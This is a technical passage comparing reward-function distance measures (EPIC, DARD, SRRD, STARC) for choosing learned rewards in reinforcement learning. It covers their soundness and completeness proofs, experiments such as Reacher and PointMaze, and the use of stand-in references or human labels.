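In Bouncing Balls, policies trained on the regression reward did very well, but EPIC put that reward at a distance of 0.690 from the true reward, nearly as far as an uncorrelated one would be. The version fitted to random pairs had a distance of only 0.014, so the large distance came from values on impossible steps that training had never corrected. Fitting candidates to random pairs would be one way to fix this, but it requires a correct reward for every impossible jump, which people who label real episodes can't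 supply. The effect was also large partly because the team chose input features for Bouncing Balls that would be vulnerable to this problem.

In Reacher, the EPIC distance to the true reward was 0.165 for the preference reward and 0.182 for the regression reward. The selection rule would therefore have chosen the preference reward, whose policies earned 32.8, over the regression reward, whose policies earned 82.3. This wrong ordering is weak evidence against EPIC, because the gap of 0.017 is small given standard errors of about 0.004 and 0.011. It is fairer to conclude that EPIC didn't distinguish the good candidate from the bad one. The distances were even closer, at 0.170 and 0.175, when computed with steps from an expert policy.

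DARD ranked the two rewards correctly, and its gap of 0.014 was nearly five times the standard error. It also ranked them correctly with expert coverage, at 0.184 for regression and 0.251 for preference. But the size of a DARD distance predicted the loss of return poorly. Return did not fall as the distance rose from 0.031 to 0.050, but it fell by more than half as the distance rose from 0.050 to 0.064. A fixed cut-off would be hard to set, particularly as the preference reward's distance grew fourfold when the coverage changed.

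The plain Pearson distance, which doesn't correct for shaping, was useless here. In Reacher with random coverage, it was between 0.368 and 0.371 for all five rewards.

To test DARD on a wider range of rewards, Wulfe and colleagues generated 128 rewards for Reacher with random weights on distance to the target, action size and reaching the target. Small DARD distances generally went with high returns. Some rewards had small distances but low returns, mostly because they were so sparse that training hadn't finished. Under random coverage, others had large distances but high returns. These rewards put almost no weight on action size, so the arm incurred a large penalty for a few steps, reached the target and then stayed there. This second group disappeared with expert coverage, which contains mostly small actions.

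### Smooth rewards and faulty models

DARD did badly in PointMaze, the maze task that Gleave and colleagues had used for EPIC. Wulfe and colleagues found that a regression reward's DARD distance to the reference reward was 0.195 with random coverage and 0.480 with expert coverage, compared with EPIC distances of 0.015 and 0.034.

The local averaging causes this. Suppose a reward is minus the distance to the goal in centimetres, and the robot moves 1 cm per step. Rewards vary by hundreds of points across the room, but by only a few between neighbouring steps. DARD subtracts the local average, which leaves only the small variation. An error of 2 points in the learned reward is negligible compared with the variation across the room, but it can exceed the variation that remains. When Wulfe and colleagues made each time step five times longer, so that neighbouring steps differed more, the DARD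 distances fell to 0.016 and 0.048. They had lengthened the steps in Reacher from the start for the same reason. This limits DARD's use in robotics, where short time steps and smooth rewards are common.

If the transition model predicts impossible states, the arbitrary reward values there affect the distance again, and two rewards that agree on every possible step may look different. If the model leaves out possible states, the distance can miss real differences. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a driving model that never predicts a collision because collisions are rare in its training data. Two rewards that differ only on collisions might then seem equivalent, unless the steps used for the comparison include some collisions.

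A milder case of this occurred in Reacher. Learned transition models gave almost the same distances as the simulator under random coverage, but with expert coverage they reduced the preference reward's distance from 0.251 to 0.210 and the regression reward's from 0.184 to 0.143. The order of the candidates did not change. With expert coverage, the arm is usually close to the target, where a tiny movement decides whether it earns the reward for arriving. The learned models tended to predict movements that were too large, which took the arm clearly out of range, where the candidates' errors are smaller.

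### When the data contain few steps

Both distances assume that the reward can be evaluated on any step. Sometimes only a log of steps and their rewards is available, and it lacks the steps needed for the averages. Nyanhongo and colleagues proposed a modified distance for such cases in 2025, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD).

One demonstration of the problem used eight states and a reward of 1 for every step, plus random potential shaping. The canonical form of this reward is zero everywhere, so any other result is an error. EPIC's estimate divides the sum of the logged rewards by the number of steps in a complete log, so it in effect counts each missing reward as zero. Over 1,000 simulations, the standard deviation of the canonical value for one step was 0 with a complete log, 2.84 with about a third of the steps missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. DARD and SRRD were both more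 stable.

SRRD's canonical form begins with a mixture of the earlier two:

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄)]

S₁ and S₂ are states that follow s′ and s, as in DARD. S₃ stands for all the starting states in the log and S₄ for the states that follow them, so the last average covers the whole log, as in EPIC. But shaping no longer cancels, because S₁ to S₄ come from four different distributions and their potentials remain. SRRD therefore adds four more averages inside the brackets:

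γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)

Here S₅ follows S₁ and S₆ follows S₂. Each added term removes one leftover potential and introduces another, and the new ones cancel in pairs. Six of the eight terms in the full formula use steps that follow the dynamics, which are the steps a log is most likely to contain. The last two include pairs that may be impossible, but some of their steps also occur in the earlier terms, so at least part of each average comes from real data.

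Nyanhongo and colleagues tested SRRD in seven domains, ranging from a grid world to StarCraft II and hospital records. They report that it consistently outperformed EPIC and DARD when transitions were sparse, including when they used other estimators or filled in missing rewards by regression. In one experiment, they learned rewards from the behaviour of different agents, then used the distances to classify the agents. SRRD gave smaller distances between rewards from the same agent and larger distances between rewards from different agents. This is useful evidence that SRRD removes shaping from sparse data, though recognising an agent is a different task from picking the reward that trains the best policy.

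They also proved that the difference in performance between the policies goes to zero as the SRRD distance does. Their theoretical comparison with EPIC and DARD assumes that the logs contain almost every step the dynamics allow. The comparison therefore applies better to logs with gaps where steps are impossible than to logs that are simply short.

### STARC's three steps

Skalse and colleagues, including Gleave, started instead from the guarantees they wanted a distance to have and worked out which distances have them. They called the resulting family STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison).

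For fixed dynamics, two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible next states without changing the average. For example, suppose the mug robot's grip on a wet handle holds with probability 0.9. A reward of 1 for holding the mug and 0 for dropping it averages 0.9, and so does a reward of 0 for holding it and 9 for dropping it. The two rewards are therefore interchangeable under these dynamics, even though the second rewards dropping the mug. If the handle gets more slippery, they are no longer interchangeable, because the average for using this grip rises under the second reward and falls under the first.

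STARC removes all three differences:

1. A canonicalisation function c removes shaping and redistribution. It must be linear, and it must give two rewards the same form only if they differ in these ways alone.
2. A norm n, which measures the size of a reward, removes scale. The standardised reward is s(R) = c(R) / n(c(R)), or zero if c(R) is zero.
3. A metric m measures the distance between the standardised rewards, so d(R₁, R₂) = m(s(R₁), s(R₂)).

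The metric can be any norm of the difference, or anything that stays within constant factors of one. Skalse and colleagues' main choice for c is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL):

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

S′ is drawn from the environment's real dynamics, and V(s) is the expected return from state s under a fixed policy, such as acting at random. The formula gives the gain or loss from taking action a once and then following the fixed policy, compared with following it from the start. It uses only possible steps, so the STARC distance between the two rewards in the five-room flat is zero.

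VAL requires only samples of next states, not equations for the dynamics, and engineers who want to know how a reward will perform in a new building can sample from that building. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that computing V takes an iterative procedure that can be about as complex as learning a policy, which is the computation that reward distances were supposed to avoid. The objection is fair for large problems, but the policy is fixed, so one set of trajectories can be used to estimate V for every candidate. VAL also keeps the safety advantage over rollouts, because it doesn't require running a policy optimised for a doubtful reward.

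### Soundness and completeness

Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the reference reward R₁, and J₂(π) its expected return under a candidate R₂. Suppose training on the candidate moves the robot from policy π₁ to policy π₂, where J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁). The loss under the reference is J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂). Skalse and colleagues divide this loss by max J₁ − min J₁, the difference between the best and worst returns any policy can get under the reference. The worst-case regret w is the largest such fraction over all pairs of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁). It is 0 if the two rewards rank policies identically and 1 if training on the candidate could take the robot from the best policy under the reference to the worst.

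A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, for every pair of rewards,

w ≤ U × d(R₁, R₂)

It is complete if there is a positive constant L such that

w ≥ L × d(R₁, R₂)

apart from a technical condition on rewards that make every policy equally good. Soundness means that a small distance guarantees a small worst-case regret. Completeness means that a large distance guarantees a large one, so the distance never condemns a harmless candidate. Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC distance has both properties on finite sets of states and actions.

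This is a stronger kind of statement than the EPIC bound, which Gleave and colleagues proved only for policies that are optimal for one of the two rewards. Real training often stops before the policy is optimal. The EPIC bound also measures regret relative to the size of the reward's values, which can be large even when the robot's choices make little difference to its return.

### Why the angle matters

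The proofs have a geometric core. For each policy, count how often it takes each possible step, with later steps counting for less. This list of numbers is the policy's occupancy measure, η. The expected return is then a simple product:

J(π) = η · R

Each policy is therefore a point, and each reward is a direction in which return increases. The points for all policies form a solid with flat faces. On the grid with nine states and five actions, a reward has 9 × 5 × 9 = 405 numbers, but the solid has only 9 × 4 = 36 dimensions. Any part of a reward perpendicular to those 36 dimensions adds the same amount to every policy's return. Canonicalisation removes this part, and normalisation removes the length of what is left, leaving only its direction.

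The upper bound holds because each policy has nearly the same return under two standardised rewards that are close together. If π₂ does at least as well as π₁ under the candidate, it can do worse than π₁ under the reference by at most the sum of two small gaps, one between each policy's returns under the two rewards.

For the lower bound, suppose the two rewards point in directions that differ by an angle θ of up to 90 degrees. The solid has some thickness in all its dimensions, so a ball of some diameter ε fits inside it. One diameter of the ball lies in the plane of the two rewards, at right angles to the candidate. The policies at its ends have equal returns under the candidate, but their returns under the reference differ by ε sin θ times the length of the reference. Training on the candidate could therefore move the robot from the better policy to the worse one.

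If the solid were a perfect ball, the worst-case regret would be exactly sin θ, which is 17% of the range at an angle of 10 degrees and half of it at 30 degrees.

### What EPIC and DARD lack

The EPIC distance is also a function of an angle. It equals sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the two canonical rewards, weighted by coverage. But this angle depends in part on components of the reward that no policy can affect, so in theory two rewards with opposite effects can have a small EPIC distance.

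For example, suppose a camera-based reference reward gives 10 when the next image is bright and −10 when it is dark. Brightness depends only on the sunlight, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The reward also gives 1 for carrying the mug with the right hand and −1 for the left. A candidate learned from the same images gives the same reward for brightness, but −1 for the right hand and 1 for the left. A robot trained on the candidate does the worst possible thing under the reference, so w is 1. But the correlation between the rewards is 99/101, or about 0.98, and their EPIC distance is only 0.10. If brightness counts for 100 instead of 10, the distance falls to 0.01. VAL averages out the sunlight and leaves two opposite rewards, which are the maximum distance apart.

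Skalse and colleagues proved by a similar construction that EPIC is not sound, whatever the dynamics. EPIC's regret bound still holds in the camera example, but it doesn't shrink as the distance does. The bound is proportional to the distance times the size of the reference reward, and the size grows exactly as fast as the distance shrinks. Skalse and colleagues argue that a loss of reward should be judged against what the robot could have gained or lost, and by that standard a distance of 0.01 guarantees nothing in this example.

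EPIC is also incomplete, because it can assign a positive distance to two reward functions that rank policies identically. Suppose only one action in one state ever earns a reward. One reward function gives 1 if the action leads to the first of two outcomes and 0.5 if it leads to the second, and another function gives the reverse. The EPIC distance between them is positive, but both rank policies by how often they take that action, whatever the dynamics. Defenders of EPIC therefore can't justify the positive distance by saying that the dynamics might change.

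DARD isn't complete in every environment either. Skalse and colleagues describe an environment with three states that follow one another in a circle whatever the agent does. Two rewards that are zero on every possible step but differ on impossible ones have a positive DARD distance there, because the last term in DARD's formula can still include impossible steps. The same thing happens if the flat has three rooms instead of five, because the jump from the first room to the kitchen then covers only two rooms and DARD's formula includes it. If the three-room candidate gives this jump 10 instead of 1, and all possible moves are equally likely under the model, the DARD distance is 0.58, compared with 0.59 for EPIC.

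Skalse and colleagues left open whether DARD is sound. The camera example suggests that it is not sound in at least one environment. All the averages in DARD's formula are zero there, so DARD gives the same distances as EPIC, 0.10 and then 0.01, while w stays at 1, and so no constant U can satisfy the definition of soundness.

### Tests of STARC

In 2023, Skalse and colleagues tested how closely 223 measures, mostly combinations of canonicalisation, norm and metric, tracked regret. They generated 192 random environments, each with 32 states and 4 actions, and 16 pairs of random rewards for each environment. For each pair, they moved from the first reward to the second in 16 equal steps, comparing the first reward with the result of each step. This gave 49,152 comparisons, ranging from near-identical rewards to unrelated ones. For each comparison, they computed the optimal policy for each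 reward and measured what fraction of the range of possible returns it lost under the other reward.

The table shows the correlation between distance and regret. The last two columns give the best and worst results over all combinations that include a normalisation step.

| Canonicalisation | L2 norm throughout | L1 norm throughout | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.633 | −0.048 |
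| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.830 | 0.052 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.861 | 0.095 |
| VAL without the averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.876 | −0.044 |
| VAL (a STARC distance) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.707 |

Using the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), as EPIC and DARD do in their original forms, EPIC had a correlation with regret of 0.778, DARD 0.782 and STARC 0.856. Switching to the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. EPIC explained about 61% of the variance in regret, and STARC with the L1 norm explained about 76%.

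STARC's advantage shrinks if we can also choose the norms for the other methods. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a version of VAL that isn't a STARC distance, because it removes shaping but not redistribution. It used a norm that weights each step by its probability under the dynamics, which has much the same effect as ignoring impossible steps. DARD reached 0.861 with the same norms. STARC's clearest advantage is its reliability. Its worst normalised version still had a correlation of 0.707, while a poor choice of norm made every other method nearly worthless.

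The test conditions also favored STARC. An action in these environments could lead to only about five of the 32 states on average, but the rewards had independent random values for all 32, so most of each reward's values were for transitions that could never happen. STARC's advantage would probably be smaller for robot rewards that depend mainly on the current state.

A second test used a continuous version of Reacher, which the theorems don't cover. Skalse and colleagues used samples to estimate a STARC distance for four rewards. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 1.41 for unrelated ones, and 2 for opposites.

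| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance | Expected relation |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with shaping | 0.90 | equivalent |
| Reward with a second, less important target | 1.26 | similar |
| Random reward | 1.38 | unrelated |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 | opposite |

The order was as expected, but the equivalent reward should have had a distance of 0. Noise in the estimates probably increases the distance whatever its sign. The selection rule depends on the order, and Skalse and colleagues don't regard the inflated values as a fundamental problem for ranking. The order could still change if noise affected one candidate much more than another, for instance because its V was harder to estimate. The inflated distances also can't usefully bound regret, since even a perfect candidate would seem to carry a large risk.

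### What the two bounds imply for choosing

Suppose two candidates, A and B, have STARC distances d_A and d_B from the reference, and A is nearer. The bounds on their worst-case regrets are

L × d_A ≤ w_A ≤ U × d_A and L × d_B ≤ w_B ≤ U × d_B

A is certain to have the lower worst-case regret only if its ceiling lies below B's floor:

U × d_A < L × d_B

So A has to be nearer by a factor of more than U/L. If U were 2 and L were 0.2, this factor would be 10. A candidate at distance 0.03 would then be certain to beat one at 0.4, because its worst-case regret would be at most 0.06 and the other's at least 0.08. A candidate at 0.05 might lose to the one at 0.4, because the upper bound on its worst-case regret would be 0.10.

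Skalse and colleagues proved that U and L exist, but their theorems don't limit the ratio between them, which depends on the shape of the solid of achievable policies. For example, suppose the solid is a flat ellipse ten times as long as it is wide, so the robot can vary its behaviour a lot in one respect and only a little in another. A small angular error then does 100 times as much harm when the reference reward points along the short axis as when it points along the long axis. U and L have to hold for every reference reward, so if we measure distance by angle, U is at least 100 times L.

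The nearer candidate can also have the higher worst-case regret. Suppose the reference reward in the same ellipse points at 45 degrees, halfway between the two axes. The selection rule would choose a candidate that is 20 degrees off towards the short axis, with a worst-case regret of 11% of the range, over one that is 30 degrees off towards the long axis, with a worst-case regret of only 7%.

Any two sound and complete distances provably agree up to constant factors, but two STARC distances can still disagree about which of two candidates is nearer to the reference. This limits Skalse and colleagues' claim that STARC is essentially a complete answer to how to measure distance between rewards. In their tests, the correlation with regret varied from 0.707 to 0.873 among normalised versions of STARC with the same canonicalisation.

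In the PointMaze experiment with EPIC, the preference reward was about 1.9 times as far from the true reward as the regression reward was. If their STARC distances had the same ratio, the bounds would show that the regression reward has lower worst-case regret only if U were less than 1.9 times L. Even then, the worst case may involve a pair of policies that training never produces.

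## The case for a stand-in reference when the true reward is unavailable

In most experiments so far, researchers could measure distances to the true reward, which Gleave and colleagues concede is rarely available outside benchmarks. Defenders of reward distances reply that researchers can still pick a good candidate with an imperfect reference if the reference's error is small enough. They suggest three substitutes: a reward fitted to better data than the candidates were, a sample of steps or images that people have labelled, and agreement among candidates learned in different ways.

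### A reward fitted to better data

Suppose an expert can say exactly how good any of the mug robot's steps is, but needs a minute for each answer. The quick version of EPIC uses about 17 million reward values, which would take the expert 32 years without a break. Gleave and colleagues instead propose that engineers ask the expert a limited number of questions once, fit a proxy reward to the answers, and compare every candidate with the proxy. Evaluating the proxy takes a fraction of a second, so the engineers can use it for any number of candidates, including ones they learn years later. The same reasoning applies to a benchmark with a proxy reward, which is quick to use once the work of building it is done.

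Engineers can also use the distance to choose which trajectories to ask people to compare. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) describes a way to select these comparisons based on how well the learned reward would align with the true one, with EPIC as one measure of alignment. Alignment should be measured on trajectories from the place where the robot will work, so if the robot will work in real kitchens, they should be real-robot trajectories, even if people answer questions about a simulator.

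### What a stand-in with a known error guarantees

Call the true reward R and the stand-in P, and suppose we know that the distance between them is at most e. Let C be the candidate nearest to the stand-in, which the selection rule chooses, and let B be the candidate that is really nearest to the true reward. Then

d(C, R) ≤ d(C, P) + e ≤ d(B, P) + e ≤ d(B, R) + 2e

The first step uses the triangle inequality, since going from C to R through P can't be shorter than going directly. The second step holds because C is at least as near to P as B is. The third step uses the triangle inequality again, going from B to P through R. So the chosen candidate is at most 2e further from the true reward than the best candidate is.

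EPIC obeys the triangle inequality because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, it is half the straight-line distance between the two canonical rewards after scaling both to the same size. Wulfe and colleagues proved the inequality for DARD, and STARC obeys it because its last step is a metric. The derivation doesn't carry over to NPEC, which isn't symmetric.

The loss can come very close to 2e. Suppose that e is 0.02 and that the rewards lie along a line, with the true reward at 0, the stand-in at 0.02, candidate B at −0.03 and candidate C at 0.069. The rule chooses C because it is 0.049 from the stand-in, while B is 0.05 from it. But C is 0.069 from the true reward and B is only 0.03 from it, so the loss is 0.039, just under the 2e limit of 0.04.

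The same reasoning shows when we can trust the order of two candidates. Each measured distance may be off by up to e in either direction. If the two measured distances differ by more than 2e, the candidate nearer to the stand-in must also be nearer to the true reward. If they differ by less, the true order may be the reverse.

The PointMaze distances show how demanding this is. Gleave and colleagues measured them to the true reward, but suppose they had got the same values using a stand-in as the reference.

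| Pair of candidates | Distances | Gap | Order is certain if e is below | Correlation the stand-in needs with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression and preference | 0.036 and 0.069 | 0.033 | 0.016 | 0.9995 |
| State-only and state-action adversarial | 0.572 and 0.776 | 0.204 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Preference and state-only adversarial | 0.069 and 0.572 | 0.503 | 0.25 | 0.87 |

A rough stand-in, with a correlation of about 0.87 with the true reward, is enough to reject the adversarial rewards in favour of the preference reward. Separating the regression reward from the preference reward requires a nearly perfect stand-in. The regression reward would not be accurate enough to serve as that stand-in, because even after 10 million training steps its distance from the true reward was more than twice the limit for this comparison.

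With a stand-in P as the reference, a STARC distance still limits the worst-case regret of the chosen candidate C under the true reward to U × (d(C, P) + e). This bound is never less than U × e, however close C is to P.

If e is small and the stand-in can be evaluated on every step the robot takes, the engineers may well do better to train the robot on the stand-in itself, because it is within e of the true reward and the chosen candidate is not guaranteed to be as close. But a benchmark builder can use the stand-in to find out which learning methods work, even if nobody ever trains a robot on it. And if a person has to supply the reference's values, or the values exist only for recorded episodes, the engineers need a candidate that runs without the person, and the stand-in can help them choose it.

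### Why e has to be a known number

We can't work out how far the stand-in is from the true reward using the candidates' distances to the stand-in, because those distances would be the same wherever the true reward was. If every candidate is within 0.05 of the stand-in, the stand-in may be close to the true reward, or the candidates may share its errors.

The amount of training isn't a reliable way to choose a stand-in either, because a stand-in can get worse with more training. In an experiment in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), the EPIC distance between the true reward and rewards learned from preferences began to rise after 400,000 training steps.

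If an expert can report the true reward, but only with a lot of effort, engineers can keep some of the expert's answers out of the fitting and use them to estimate e. This is easiest when the reward depends only on the state a step leads to, because e is then the Pearson distance between the stand-in's values and the expert's answers. For other rewards, the engineers also need the expert's averages over many steps, which requires much of the querying they wanted to avoid.

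All the distances in the derivation must also use the same coverage distribution. Gleave and colleagues' Mirage reward matches the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. With steps from a random policy, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017, less than half that of the regression reward, so an engineer who measured e this way would have approved Mirage as a stand-in. With steps from a mixture of random and expert behaviour, the distance was 0.397. Policies trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4 in the training maze, about as bad as those trained on the worst adversarial reward.

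Some kinds of data also can't determine a reward closely enough for EPIC, even in unlimited quantities. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible next states, can produce two rewards whose EPIC distance is arbitrarily close to 1. If the dynamics are fixed, a person who maximises expected reward would give the same demonstrations under either. A stand-in fitted only to such demonstrations must be about 0.5 or more from one of the two, and that one may be the true reward. If e is 0.5, two candidates' distances to the stand-in would have to differ by more than 1 to guarantee their ranking, but EPIC distances never exceed 1. STARC avoids this problem because it ignores redistribution.

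### People's labels as the reference

A reward fitted to a smaller set of human labels can also serve as a reference. Wulfe and colleagues describe a team that has many demonstrations, some of them possibly poor, and several inverse reinforcement learning algorithms to choose from. To avoid training and testing policies, the team fits a benchmark reward to a small number of demonstrations whose rewards people have labelled at considerable cost. It then picks the algorithm whose reward is nearest to the benchmark. Wulfe and colleagues argue that a reward similar to the benchmark is similar to the one the experts defined by hand and should therefore be preferred. They did not test this proposal.

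Their second application concerns a robot already in use. Its makers regularly retrain its reward on new data, but they don't want the reward to drift away from a version that has worked well. They compare each new reward with the old one on the old reward's validation data. A small distance supports adopting the new reward, and a large one is a reason to inspect the steps on which the two differ. Unlike most stand-ins, this reference has a record of good behaviour in the field. But if the makers accept any new version within 0.05 of the last, ten updates could take the reward as far as 0.5 from the original. They can prevent this by also comparing each new version with the original.

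Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used labelled images as a stand-in reference in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. Their candidate reward functions came from CLIP, a family of models that convert images and sentences into lists of numbers so that matching pairs are close together. The reward for a simulated humanoid was the similarity between a picture of it and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". No true reward for kneeling existed, so a member of the team labelled each picture in a set as showing the goal or not.

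CLIP rewards depend only on the current picture, so the EPIC distance is again just the Pearson distance between scores and labels. Since the labels are all 0 or 1, the correlation has a simple form:

ρ = (σ_label / σ_score) × (average score of goal pictures − average score of other pictures)

Here σ is a standard deviation. Suppose 20% of the pictures show kneeling, which gives the labels a standard deviation of 0.4. If the kneeling pictures score 0.30 on average, the others score 0.25, and all the scores together have a standard deviation of 0.04, the correlation is (0.4 / 0.04) × 0.05 = 0.5. The EPIC distance is also 0.5. This distance gets smaller as the model separates the two groups more clearly.

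Across four CLIP models tested on the kneeling task, the distance to the labels fell smoothly as model size increased. A trial counted as a success if the policy knelt for at least half of the episode. Policies trained on the three smaller models never succeeded, while those trained on the largest succeeded in 100% of trials. Choosing the reward closest to the labels would have meant picking the only one that worked, using only labelled pictures. This supports using labelled references, although the result covers one task and two random starts per model.

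The distances did not predict that the second-best model would fail completely, and Rocamonde and colleagues note that the point at which training starts to succeed is hard to predict. The choice of pictures may have contributed to this, because they came from training with the largest model and may not have included the poses that a smaller model wrongly rewards and that a policy trained on it would find.

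Yes-or-no labels also make some good rewards look bad. Suppose the true reward gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 to five pictures of a robot that is progressively closer to kneeling, and a labeller marks only the last one as kneeling. The labeller has made no mistake, but the correlation between the labels and the true reward is 0.71, and their EPIC distance, e, is 0.38. The order of two candidates would therefore be certain only if their distances differed by more than 0.76. This threshold, 2e, is a worst case, so a smaller difference doesn't mean that the order will usually be wrong. The kneeling result suggests that coarse labels can still be enough to pick the right candidate.

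Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025) used finer labels in *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, where a physical robot arm assembling furniture had to pick up a leg, insert it into a hole and screw it in. People had marked the subtask under way at each moment of 300 expert demonstrations. The resulting label goes up each time the robot completes a subtask, and the team treated it as the true reward. They then trained a video-based reward, REDS, to minimise its EPIC distance from the labels.

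On new demonstrations, the REDS reward was 0.071 from the labels, while three other rewards were between 0.60 and 0.70 away. The team first trained the arm on recorded demonstrations, then through 150 episodes of practice.

| Reward | EPIC distance from labels | Subtasks completed before practice | Subtasks completed after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| REDS | 0.071 | 1.10 | 2.45 |
| VIPER, based on a video prediction model | 0.704 | 1.10 | 1.25 |
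| DrS, which needed a person to identify the subtasks | not reported | 1.05 | 1.10 |

The reward nearer to the reference led to much better behaviour on real hardware, but only REDS and VIPER have both a distance and a robot result. REDS also had an advantage because its training minimised the distance later used to compare it with the other rewards. Its small distance shows that it had learned to reproduce the labels on new videos. The arm's performance is the evidence that those labels were worth reproducing.

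These labels show why engineers may not be able to train on their reference. The labels exist only for recorded demonstrations, and a person would have to mark the subtasks during live practice, as DrS required. REDS instead infers the subtask from the video.

Besides minimizing the distance, Kim and colleagues trained REDS to give higher values to later moments of an expert demonstration. They added this because the labels are constant within each subtask, so a reward that copied them perfectly would be at distance zero but would not show whether the arm was getting closer to the hole. In simulated tasks, performance got worse when they left this part out, and also when they replaced the EPIC objective with ordinary regression to the labels.

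In the simulated tasks, the team measured EPIC distance from the benchmark's hand-written rewards instead. On a pushing task, REDS had a distance of 0.54, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.42, yet agents trained on REDS did better than agents trained on the hand-written reward. With the hand-written reward as the reference, the selection rule would have ranked an exact copy of that reward above REDS.

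Disagreement between people limits how accurate their labels can all be. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two team members rated clips of robot behaviour. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 on whether the robot completed the task and 0.54 on whether it did so naturally. If we treat these as ordinary correlations, the raters were at Pearson distances of 0.29 and 0.48 from each other. By the triangle inequality, at least one rater must then be at least about 0.15 from the correct ratings for completion, and at least one must be about 0.24 or more from them for naturalness. Averaging several people's labels reduces errors that differ from person to person, but not errors about things nobody can see in the clip, such as how hard a robot presses on a patient's arm.

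### Agreement among candidates

When a team has neither a better data set nor labels to spare, Gleave and colleagues suggest computing the distances between the candidate rewards and looking for clusters. They argue that a larger cluster is more likely to be correct because several methods produced similar results. Methods that get the reward right all produce something close to the true reward, so their results are also close to each other. There are many ways to get a reward wrong, so methods that fail for unrelated reasons should produce different rewards.

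The PointMaze rewards would probably have passed this test. Gleave and colleagues report only their distances from the true reward, but the triangle inequality limits the distances between them. The two good rewards, regression and preference, can be at most 0.036 + 0.069 = 0.105 apart. The two adversarial rewards must be at least 0.204 from each other and at least 0.50 from either good reward. The good rewards are therefore the closest pair, and a team could have found them without the true reward. But the cluster has only two members, and both were learned from data generated from the true reward, so this example doesn't test what happens when the data are wrong.

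The agent-classification experiment by Nyanhongo and colleagues suggests that distances can group learned rewards sensibly, but a team that relies on clusters also needs the largest cluster to be close to the true reward.

For this reason, Gleave and colleagues suggest closely examining one member of a cluster, using methods for interpreting what a trained network has learned. If this member turns out to be within e of the true reward, any other reward at distance r from it is within r + e of the true reward. The examined reward can then serve as a stand-in reference for the whole cluster. It makes sense to choose one near the centre, where r is small for all the others. Current interpretation methods don't normally produce a number for e, however, so in practice the inspection is more likely to reveal a serious error than to establish a guarantee.

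The argument from agreement depends on the candidates' errors being independent. Suppose each of three methods has a 50% chance of learning a reward close to the true one, and otherwise learns one of ten equally likely wrong rewards. If the methods err independently, the chance that all three are right is 0.5³ = 0.125, and the chance that all three learn the same wrong reward is 10 × 0.05³ = 0.00125. The probability that they are right, given that they agree, is therefore about 99%.

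Now suppose all three methods use the same labels, and there is a 20% chance that the labels contain an error all three will learn. The chance that they agree and are right falls to 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1, and the chance that they agree and are wrong rises to about 0.2. If they agree, the probability that they are right is now only about 33%.

Training the same network from several random starts produces candidates that are much less independent than their number suggests, because they all learn from the same people and the same data. It can still expose errors that come from chance. Using different algorithms doesn't solve this problem if they share an assumption. For example, three rewards fitted with the usual formula for how people choose between clips could all undervalue a clip in which the car escapes with a scrape. A cluster would be more convincing if it included one reward learned from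 demonstrations, one from comparisons by other people, and one from labels on episodes that neither of the others used.

The size of a cluster also depends on which rewards the engineers chose to train. If they train ten versions with one method and one version with each of two other methods, the ten will probably form the largest cluster whether or not they are right, so they should count as one vote.

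## The case for checking rewards against human judgements instead

Reward learning is useful when nobody can write down the true reward. Michaud, Gleave and Russell therefore objected in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) that EPIC alone gives little insight into how accurate learned rewards are in the real world. People can instead check the candidates themselves, either by examining how a reward works or by comparing its ranking of robot behaviour with their own.

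### Inspecting the reward itself

A passenger on the way to the airport may not be able to predict the driver's next turn, but knows where the car will end up. Michaud and colleagues use this example to argue that a goal is often simpler than the behaviour that achieves it, so a reward may be easier to understand than a policy. They applied three techniques to rewards that take images as input:

- Gradient saliency maps show how much the reward changes when each pixel changes slightly.
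- Occlusion maps show how much it changes when a region of the image is blurred.
- Altered inputs are images that the researchers edit by hand to test a guess about what the reward depends on.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal square in one of two corners of a grid. The true reward was 1 for covering the goal and 0 otherwise, and the team fitted a network directly to these values. The saliency maps showed that the network relied almost entirely on the image after each step. This was surprising because the agent hides the goal by covering it, so only the image before the step shows where the goal was. The team guessed that the network output 0 if a goal was visible and 1 if not. Tests on altered images supported this guess, since the output was close to 1 when there was no goal and close to 0 when the agent covered one of two goals, leaving the other visible.

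This rule gives the right values on the original grid, but it would also reward an agent for destroying the goal. Similarly, a mug robot that gets a reward of 1 whenever no dirty mug is visible could earn it by throwing a blanket over the table.

The researchers found another shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest, where the network relied mostly on the score display. In Breakout, the display updates one step too late to be useful, and the network relied on the ball instead.

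These techniques show when a reward's values change, but not whether the change affects behaviour. On a grid with two goals, the learned reward's values were clearly wrong, yet policies trained on it did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. Inspection can therefore give engineers a reason to distrust a candidate, but they can't tell from it which of two candidates will produce the better robot.

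### Replacing the reference reward with a ranking

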